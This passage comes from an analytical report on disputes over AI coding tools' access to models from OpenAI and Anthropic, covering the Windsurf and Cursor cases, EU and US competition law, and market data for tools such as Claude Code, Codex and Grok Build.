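The outcome suggests that ownership mattered more than capacity. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and on 14 July another AI coding company, Cognition, announced that it was buying the rest of Windsurf. Two days later, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic was getting new capacity from Amazon, so the shortage may have eased, but it is unlikely to have eased that same week by coincidence.

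### OpenAI and xAI lose Claude

On 1 August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code while they prepared to launch GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI replied that it had used Claude for benchmarking and safety work, which is standard in the industry.

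Anthropic said it would still allow access for those two purposes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that the company did not clarify whether OpenAI would qualify. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and noted that it had not restricted Anthropic's access to OpenAI's models in return.

In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI's developers from using Claude in Cursor. It kept supplying Cursor and blocked only that one customer. After Claude stopped responding, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff in a memo that Cursor had said Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against "all its major competitors". VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* links the block to a clause in Anthropic's terms that forbids using Claude to build a competing product.

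That same week Anthropic blocked OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that had been posing as Claude Code so its users could run it on flat-rate Claude subscriptions. Anthropic blamed bugs it couldn't diagnose. Developers suspected the reason was cost. One estimated that a month of heavy use on a $200 plan could cost over $1,000 at API prices. In May, Anthropic let outside agents back onto its paid plans but charged their use to a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). That change fits the cost explanation better than the bug explanation.

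| Who lost access | Notice | Supplier's stated reason | Did access return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Under a week | Reported sale to OpenAI, limited computing power | Yes, for paying users, after about six weeks |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Unclear | Breach of terms | Perhaps for benchmarking and safety tests |
| xAI staff, January 2026 | Apparently none | Ban on use by competitors | Unclear |
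| Cursor, planned for November 2026 | 76 days | Distrust of SpaceX | Never lost it, but got no new models for three months |

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's and xAI's access to Claude because of what it said they had done with it, or because they were competitors. Windsurf and Cursor faced restrictions because of a actual or expected buyer. Anthropic acted before anyone had bought Windsurf, because of an expected sale that never happened, whereas OpenAI waited until SpaceX owned Cursor. In both cases the supplier held back its newest model but still allowed access through users' own API keys.

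The two disputes also ended differently. Windsurf got direct access to Claude after OpenAI dropped out as a buyer. Cursor kept OpenAI's models even though SpaceX still owned it, and OpenAI says this was because the protections had changed.

Anthropic has also responded differently to different changes of owner. It kept supplying Cursor under SpaceX, and IDC suggests that Cursor fared better than Windsurf because Anthropic needs SpaceX's data centers.

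### The EU's switching rules

The EU's Data Act, whose rules on cloud services took effect on 12 September 2025, makes it easier for customers to leave a provider. Constantin argued in August that these rules do not help customers when a provider drops them, and she is right about the switching rules.

Article 23 requires providers to remove obstacles that stop customers from moving to another provider or using several at once, as the law firm DLA Piper explains. Customers must be able to leave with no more than two months' notice, and the move must normally take no longer than 30 days, according to Chan, Smallwood and colleagues, lawyers at Mills & Reeve. Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act* adds that the contract stays in force during the move and that, from 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. These duties all begin when the customer decides to leave, and none obliges a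 provider to renew a contract or to keep one it has the right to cancel.

Suppose a software company in Munich had paid for Cursor mainly to use OpenAI's models. After the August announcement, the rules could have helped it move its data and settings to another coding tool. They would not have let it require OpenAI to keep supplying Cursor, because the right belongs to whoever has a contract with the provider, as Taylor Wessing, another law firm, points out. The Munich company's contract was with Cursor. Cursor did have a contract with OpenAI, but it is an American company, and the rules protect customers in the EU.

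The rules may not even cover access to an AI model. They apply to "data processing services", which can include software sold over the internet, but Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud switching under the EU Data Act* describes a "regulatory grey zone" in which providers must assess each service separately.

Another part of the Data Act, Article 13, does deal with suppliers that leave. It presumes that a contract term is unfair if it lets one business cancel at unreasonably short notice, unless there are serious grounds for doing so. But the article covers only terms that concern data and that one side imposed on the other. Cursor presumably negotiated its custom contract, and 76 days' notice is not obviously too short. Windsurf's five days' notice would have been a better test of the rule.

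### When US law requires a company to supply a rival

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies, forbids companies to gain or keep a monopoly by unfairly excluding competitors. It creates no general duty to do business with them, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Trinko in 2004. The Court reasoned that companies would invest less if they had to share the results, and that judges are poorly suited to setting prices and terms between competitors.

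In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, applied the same rule to Apple. Apple had stopped sharing data from an old heart-rate algorithm with outside developers, and one of them, AliveCor, sued. The court recognized two exceptions, but AliveCor did not argue one and failed to prove the other.

The exception AliveCor left out comes from a 1985 case about ski resorts in Aspen, Colorado. One company owned three of the four mountains there, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because giving up profitable sales made sense only as a way of hurting the competitor. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under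 President Biden, stresses in *Antitrust for the AI Era* (2026) that this exception still applies. He cites a 2020 ruling in which an appeals court rejected Comcast's argument that Trinko had abolished it. That court gave weight to a long business relationship that had produced a joint offering.

SpaceX could have based an argument on this. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, and together they offered developers a product that neither sold alone. IDC wrote that OpenAI was "willing to sacrifice revenue" from Cursor to control how its models reached developers, and a similar statement in OpenAI's own emails would have helped SpaceX's case. But unlike the ski company, OpenAI was still willing to sell at retail. Any developer could have bought its models at the list price and used at least some of them inside Cursor.

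SpaceX would also have had to show that OpenAI had a monopoly, or was dangerously close to one. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel cites an old case against the aluminum maker Alcoa as setting the minimum at 65 percent of the market. Ramzanali and Rajan put OpenAI's share of 2025 spending on access to AI models at 27 percent, compared with 40 percent for Anthropic and 21 percent for Google. These figures are year-old estimates by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Even so, OpenAI's true share would have to be more than twice the estimate to reach the minimum.

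The exception AliveCor failed to prove covers "essential facilities", things that competitors need and can't reasonably build or get elsewhere, such as the only railway bridge into a city. Courts rarely accept such claims. The Network Law Review called it troubling that the Ninth Circuit treated this as a separate exception, given the Supreme Court's skepticism.

Cursor would have been a poor candidate. It also offered models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, which Channel Insider calls a "cushion". Truell put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at 5 percent, which would have helped OpenAI in court. SpaceX could have argued that Astra had no equal at release, but that lead would have had to last, and competitors release new models every few months.

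### When EU law requires it

EU law starts from a similar freedom but limits it somewhat more. Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids a dominant company to abuse its position. A company can be dominant with a smaller market share than US courts normally require for a monopoly, but the European Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40 percent.

In EU law, the usual test for a dominant company's refusal to supply comes from a 1998 case about newspapers. Oscar Bronner, who owned a small Austrian daily, wanted a larger publisher to carry his paper in its home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said he would have to show that the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from him, that it had no objective justification, and that the network was indispensable. The network wasn't indispensable, because he could distribute the paper by post and through shops and kiosks,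 even though these were less convenient.

Cursor's position was much like Bronner's, since Claude, Gemini and Grok could do the same kind of work even if some developers liked them less. But two other lines of cases would have helped Cursor. EU courts are harder on a dominant company that cuts off an existing customer than on one that refuses a new one. And in February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice dropped the indispensability requirement for digital platforms built for outside developers to use. OpenAI's API is arguably such a platform, although the case was about making an app work with Android Auto, not reselling a model. A platform owner can still refuse access if it would endanger the platform's security or integrity.

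If OpenAI were dominant, European law might therefore have required it to justify the planned cutoff, and Musk's testimony about distillation would have been its best evidence. With a market share near 27 percent, the case against OpenAI would fail before a court considered whether the cutoff was justified.

### Genuine reason or pretext?

Suppliers need some freedom to refuse. If a model maker had to prove distillation before cutting off a customer it suspected, the customer might finish copying the model first. The argument is stronger for a model as dangerous as Astra. Even Ramzanali and Rajan, who want much stricter rules, would allow exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates security risks.

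In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) argues against regulating the industry in advance. He finds that deals between large technology platforms and AI developers most likely reflect an efficient division of labor, in which the platforms supply money and computing power and the developers specialize in models and applications. He mainly addresses why companies form such partnerships, so his argument applies only indirectly to a supplier that ends one.

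A safety exception is open to abuse because the supplier decides when to use it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell coding tools of their own. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, call Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf a "kill switch". Some experts reply that leadership in AI changes too quickly for anyone to abuse it, but Ramzanali and Rajan argue that even a temporary lead can put developers who depend on a model at serious risk. A coding tool that loses the best model for six months may have few customers left by the time a better model is available.

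Both papers propose a neutrality rule, like the one that once stopped American broadband companies from slowing competitors' video. A model maker could charge different prices for different levels of service, but it could not unreasonably discriminate between customers in similar positions or favor its own applications. Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That seems right, since nobody accused Windsurf of wrongdoing.

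Cursor is a harder case because OpenAI could have argued that a customer whose owner had admitted to distilling its models was not in a similar position to other customers. SpaceX could have replied that Cursor itself had done nothing wrong. A regulator or court would then have had to decide how much a buyer's record counts against the company it buys. The rule would also bind SpaceX, and would probably require it to offer Grok to other coding tools on terms comparable to Grok Build's.

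Without such a rule, the best way to test a supplier's explanation is to look at how it treats other customers and whether it tried anything milder. OpenAI gave Astra to GitHub Copilot, which also competes with Codex, within a day of release, so it wasn't cutting off every rival tool. But GitHub belongs to Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI. The December agreement also shows that OpenAI could accept a milder solution than a cutoff. Its safety explanation looks weaker if it refused to discuss one before August, and stronger if SpaceX was the one that refused.

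### Regulators

IDC's analysis of the planned cutoff, published six days after the announcement, describes it only as a commercial contest and mentions no regulator. Competition authorities often make inquiries without announcing them, so one may have done so here. After the December agreement, they had little reason to continue any inquiry, since the cutoff never happened and SpaceX had no obvious reason to complain.

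Regulators have been looking at related problems. The US Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips to serve a model maker it had partnered with, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. Perkins Coie's *Antitrust Newsletter* (2026) reported early in the year that European authorities were starting to examine how competition might suffer at each stage of the AI business, from building models to distributing them. But Ramzanali and Wheeler write that the European Commission decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act, its special rules for the largest technology platforms, to generative AI services.

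The Commission has been more willing to act when the supplier is clearly powerful. In December 2025 it opened a case against Meta, which had changed its terms to keep competing AI assistants off WhatsApp. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the Commission later issued a temporary order restoring their access. ChatGPT wrote that post, so the details of the order need checking against the Commission's own documents. Meta's position is very different from OpenAI's, because an AI company has to go through Meta to reach people on WhatsApp, while a coding tool that loses OpenAI's models can still buy Anthropic's or Google's.

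## How does the agreement affect competition among AI coding tools?

The December agreement keeps OpenAI's models in Grok Build, a well-known coding tool with a fairly small share of the market. Businesses spend about 70 percent of their AI coding budgets on two tools sold by model makers, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. For now, OpenAI and SpaceX probably both gain more by keeping the agreement than by ending it. OpenAI could still weaken it by delaying new models, and SpaceX could do so by steering users to Grok.

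### The market in late 2026

By September 2026, businesses were spending on AI coding tools at a rate of $34 billion a year, according to *2026* (2026), a report on corporate AI by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Claude Code and Codex together took $24 billion of that. A year earlier, model makers' coding agents had earned about $1 billion. The other tools shared $10 billion, nearly three times as much as the year before. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) names Cursor, Cognition and Factory as the leaders among these. If all of Cursor's roughly $2.6 billion in annualized revenue came from businesses, it had about 8 percent of the market. Its true share is probably lower, because many individuals pay for Cursor themselves.

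These figures are rough. Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, combined its own estimates with a September survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, attributes the survey to the polling firm Morning Consult. Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* put the market at only $9.8 billion to $11.0 billion in April. Spending may have tripled in five months, but the two firms probably also count different things. Claude Code alone passed $10 billion in annualized revenue by the end of April, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

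The table compares the main tools by two other measures. The share of developers comes from *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professionals by JetBrains, which sells coding software itself. The weekly counts come from Amplifying (2026), which tracks pull requests, or proposed changes, that coding agents submit to public projects on GitHub.

| Tool | Owner | Whose models it mainly runs | Developers using it at work, May–July | Public pull requests, one week in November |
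|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Its owner's | 39% | 1.9 million |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | OpenAI's, Anthropic's and others' | 21% | No reliable count |
| Codex | OpenAI | Its owner's | 16% | 286,000 |
| Cursor, now Grok Build | SpaceX | Its owner's and competitors' | 12% | 107,000 |
| Antigravity | Google | Its owner's | 6% | No count |
| Devin | Cognition | Largely other companies' | No figure | 14,774 |

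Claude Code's share in the survey more than doubled from 18 percent in January, and Codex's rose from 3 percent. Cursor's fell from 18 percent to 12, with the steepest drop in China. The decline came before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor and before OpenAI withheld any models, so neither can explain it. But SpaceX's option to buy Cursor, announced in April, may have deterred some developers.

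The pull request counts leave out the private projects where most companies keep their code, and they understate the use of tools that don't label their work. Amplifying's figure for Copilot fell by 99 percent in four weeks, which is almost certainly a counting error. Even so, Claude Code's count is about 18 times Cursor's, and labeling alone can't explain a gap that wide.

OpenAI's user numbers are harder to compare. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put Codex at more than 5 million weekly users in June, about a fifth of them office workers rather than developers. By the end of September the company reported over 35 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), but that figure also included ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. According to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), OpenAI had turned the Codex desktop app into the new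 ChatGPT desktop app in July, so many of the new users may never write code.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make both the tool and the model inside it. Microsoft and Cognition depend heavily on models from other companies, and SpaceX has its own models but still needs its competitors'. According to Menlo Ventures, Anthropic now receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on access to models and OpenAI receives 31 percent. Both shares have grown since last year, while Google's has dropped to 9 percent. A tool that resells the most popular models therefore has two main suppliers, and both sell a competing tool. OpenAI's share is still well below the level at which competition law would normally restrict it, but Anthropic's is now high enough that competition law could become an issue in Europe.

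### How far behind is Grok?

Musk told Cursor's staff in August that his AI company had "fallen behind", unlike Tesla and the rest of SpaceX, which he called dominant. He reportedly said he wasn't used to losing and that Grok badly needed to catch up. Five anonymous insiders described the remarks to The Information, and *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) relays their account. Musk has been nearly as blunt in public, writing in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and saying in November that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

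Musk's employees seem to have agreed with him. Pearl cites a Bloomberg report that xAI staff who used AI to write code often chose Claude over Grok. Musk's remarks are better evidence than most claims companies make about their own models, because he had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

Test scores suggest a smaller gap. On CursorBench, Cursor's own test of coding ability, Grok 4.7 scored between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, about five points from each. But a model trained with Cursor may do better on Cursor's test than in an unfamiliar project. On a different software engineering test in July, Grok 4.5 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 17 points. The gap may have narrowed since then, or Cursor's test may favor Grok. It's unclear which, because both the tests and the models differ.

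GPT-5.6 Sol is also a generation behind OpenAI's current models. Grok's lead of less than five points over Sol is weak evidence of how Grok compares with GPT-6 Astra, which is the comparison Grok Build subscribers now have to make.

Without third-party models, Grok Build would rely on a model that is good but, as SpaceX admits, not the best. Losing only OpenAI's models would hurt less, because Claude, which had the highest of the three CursorBench scores, would still be available. But SpaceX would then depend on Anthropic, which owns the most popular competing tool, for nearly everything Grok couldn't do well. OpenAI's models are valuable to SpaceX partly because they make Anthropic's easier to replace.

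### Would OpenAI earn more by leaving?

In August, OpenAI wrote that it cared deeply about its models "being broadly available for developers". OpenAI earns money whenever a Grok Build user picks one of its models, though it would usually prefer to have that user as a Codex customer.

Whether OpenAI would gain financially by withdrawing its models from Grok Build depends on how many developers would switch to Codex to keep using them. Suppose 100 developers use the models in Grok Build and each brings OpenAI $20 a month in profit, or $2,000 in total. If OpenAI withdrew the models and 50 of those developers moved to Codex, it would need to make $40 a month in profit from each of them to break even. If only 16 moved, it would need $125 from each.

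Sixteen is a reasonable first guess for how many of the 100 would move to Codex. It assumes that all 100 would leave Grok Build and spread across the other tools in JetBrains' survey in proportion to how many developers already use each one, with about 40 going to Claude Code. People who already prefer OpenAI's models would probably choose Codex more often than this assumes, and OpenAI would also keep some sales through Copilot and personal keys. Both make withdrawal look better for OpenAI, but many of the 100 would stay in Grok Build and switch to Claude or Grok.

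Cursor's subscribers had no GPT-6 models for three months, which partly tested whether withholding them would push users to Codex. If many had moved in the autumn, Codex's activity should have risen. Amplifying found that public pull requests from Codex and from Cursor each fell by about 10 percent in the four weeks to 23 November, while Claude Code's rose by 19 percent. One month of public data is weak evidence, and people could have moved earlier, but the data don't suggest that withholding GPT-6 sent many Cursor users to Codex.

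OpenAI could gain more by giving Grok Build worse access to its models than by ending the agreement. It might release each new model in Codex a few weeks before Grok Build gets it. OpenAI would then keep the income from its older models in Grok Build, while Codex attracted the developers who most want the newest model when they have the most reason to switch. Such a delay would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary engineering schedule. OpenAI could also serve Codex customers first when computing power is short.

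A model maker can also favor its own tool through price. New Grok Build customers pay OpenAI's list price for every token, but JetBrains notes that developers can run Codex on a ChatGPT subscription. One developer estimates that Anthropic's flat-rate plans can be worth five times their price. If ChatGPT subscriptions are anywhere near as generous, heavy users have a good reason to leave Grok Build even when it has every OpenAI model on the day of release.

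### What SpaceX earns when a subscriber picks OpenAI

SpaceX's finances are less hostile to outside models than they were in August, because new subscribers now pay for those models separately.

A Premium subscriber who does the month of work from the earlier example with OpenAI's everyday model pays $84, of which $54 covers OpenAI's list price and $30 is the subscription. If SpaceX pays OpenAI the list price, it keeps the $30 and hardly has to run Grok for her. If she switches to Grok and stays within her allowance, SpaceX still gets $30 but must also pay for the computing. In the short run, she is therefore more profitable when she uses OpenAI's model. A team customer is more profitable still, because SpaceX adds a surcharge to most outside models.

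SpaceX still wants her to use Grok, for reasons beyond a month's revenue and costs. A developer who sends everything to OpenAI could get the same model through Codex and stop paying the $30. Her Grok sessions can also help train the next Grok, if her privacy settings allow it, without raising questions about training on a competitor's outputs. Musk also said he bought Cursor to catch up. Pearl reports that he told the staff AI would become too advanced for humans to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. If he believes that, he is unlikely to be content with reselling GPT-6 for long.

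SpaceX could most easily move users to Grok by keeping OpenAI's models in the menu but making them less prominent. It could make Grok the default, list it first, or tune the harness to Grok before adapting it to other models. It could also change how Auto divides requests among models. Many Auto users wouldn't notice, since they chose it to avoid thinking about models.

### When would either company want out?

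The companies' incentives depend mostly on how good Grok becomes, and they tend to move in opposite directions.

| If this happens | OpenAI would have reason to | SpaceX would have reason to |
|---|---|---|
| Grok matches OpenAI's best model | Stay, since users who lost its models would mostly switch to Grok | Promote Grok and offer OpenAI worse terms |
| OpenAI moves well ahead of everyone | Give the new model to Codex first | Accept stricter terms to get it quickly |
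| Anthropic stops supplying Grok Build | Stay and ask for a better price | Keep OpenAI almost regardless of cost |
| Computing power becomes scarce | Serve its own customers first | Move users to Grok, if it has chips to spare |
| Grok Build keeps losing developers | Worry less about losing the account | Keep every model it can get |

If Grok catches up, SpaceX will find it easier to do without OpenAI, but it still won't gain much by removing OpenAI's models, because new subscribers pay for those themselves. SpaceX is more likely to move them down the menu. OpenAI would be foolish to leave, because it would lose its remaining users in the tool to Grok. But it might leave even at a loss if it suspects that Grok improved partly by copying its models' outputs.

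If Grok stays behind OpenAI's models, OpenAI would have more reason to end the agreement, because withdrawing its models would then do the most damage to Grok Build and more of the users who left would move to Codex. SpaceX would have every reason to keep the agreement, but OpenAI would decide whether it continued.

By the same arithmetic, Anthropic should be more tempted than OpenAI to withdraw its models. If about 40 of every 100 departing developers went to Claude Code, Anthropic would need two and a half times its present profit per person to break even, compared with about six times for OpenAI. But Anthropic rents a great deal of computing power from SpaceX. It also earns most of its income by selling access to its models, so it can't risk looking unreliable to those customers often. 虎嗅网 puts Claude Code's annualized revenue above $14 billion in June, when Anthropic as a whole was heading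 for about $65 billion, and says most of the rest came from model access.

### Open tools, or tools that depend on competitors?

The agreement gives developers more choice, because they can again send the same bug to Grok, Claude and GPT-6 in one program and keep the best repair. It also puts some pressure on prices, since users can see that OpenAI's everyday model costs less than Grok in the earlier example. A supplier and a competitor who were exchanging insults in August agreed on terms, which should encourage anyone else whose tool gets a new owner.

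The agreement may mean little for competition, partly because Grok Build isn't an independent tool. Its owner, SpaceX, competes with its suppliers, and its two main suppliers each have products that compete with Grok Build. The companies have published no end date and no promise about future models, so developers can choose OpenAI's models in Grok Build only as long as that suits both companies. Developers had no say in the August decision or the December one.

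That objection is right about Grok Build, and judging by the usage figures, the problem seems to be wider. Copilot and Cursor both offered models from several makers throughout the first half of 2026, and both lost ground in JetBrains' survey, with Copilot falling from 29 percent to 21 percent over a year. Claude Code and Codex grew quickly while running their owners' models. Developers like having a choice of models, but evidently not enough to turn down a better or cheaper product from the company that makes the model. OpenAI's return removes one reason to leave Grok Build, but it doesn't give the tool an advantage over Copilot, which got Astra three months earlier.

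Smaller companies may find it harder to get a similar agreement. SpaceX could bargain with OpenAI from a strong position because it has a competing model, vast data centers and one of the best-known coding tools. Factory has nothing comparable, and Cognition's Windsurf lost direct access to Claude in 2025 on less than a week's notice. If model suppliers routinely require strict controls on outputs, small companies may also find them expensive to build. Still, the tools outside the big two nearly tripled their sales in a year, and Devin's public pull requests rose 39 percent in four weeks, so companies can clearly grow while depending on other companies' models.

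Developers can also use competing agents without relying on a reseller's contract. JetBrains lets them run Claude's agent, Codex and Copilot side by side in its editors, and connects dozens of others, including Cursor, through a shared standard called the Agent Client Protocol. Each agent comes from its own maker, so no tool owner has to negotiate for the models. A maker can still refuse access, as Anthropic did when it blocked OpenCode, but the developer would lose only one agent in a dispute between two companies.

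Models with downloadable weights give a coding tool something to fall back on if OpenAI or Anthropic leaves, because nobody can switch off a copy that a company already runs on its own machines. According to 岳, they handled 19 percent of the tokens American businesses used in September, up from 11 percent a year earlier, at an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. But they accounted for only 4 percent of spending on models, down from 6 percent, and 89 percent of that went to Chinese models, which some American companies won't use. They are not yet much of a threat to OpenAI or Anthropic for the work on which businesses spend most of their money.
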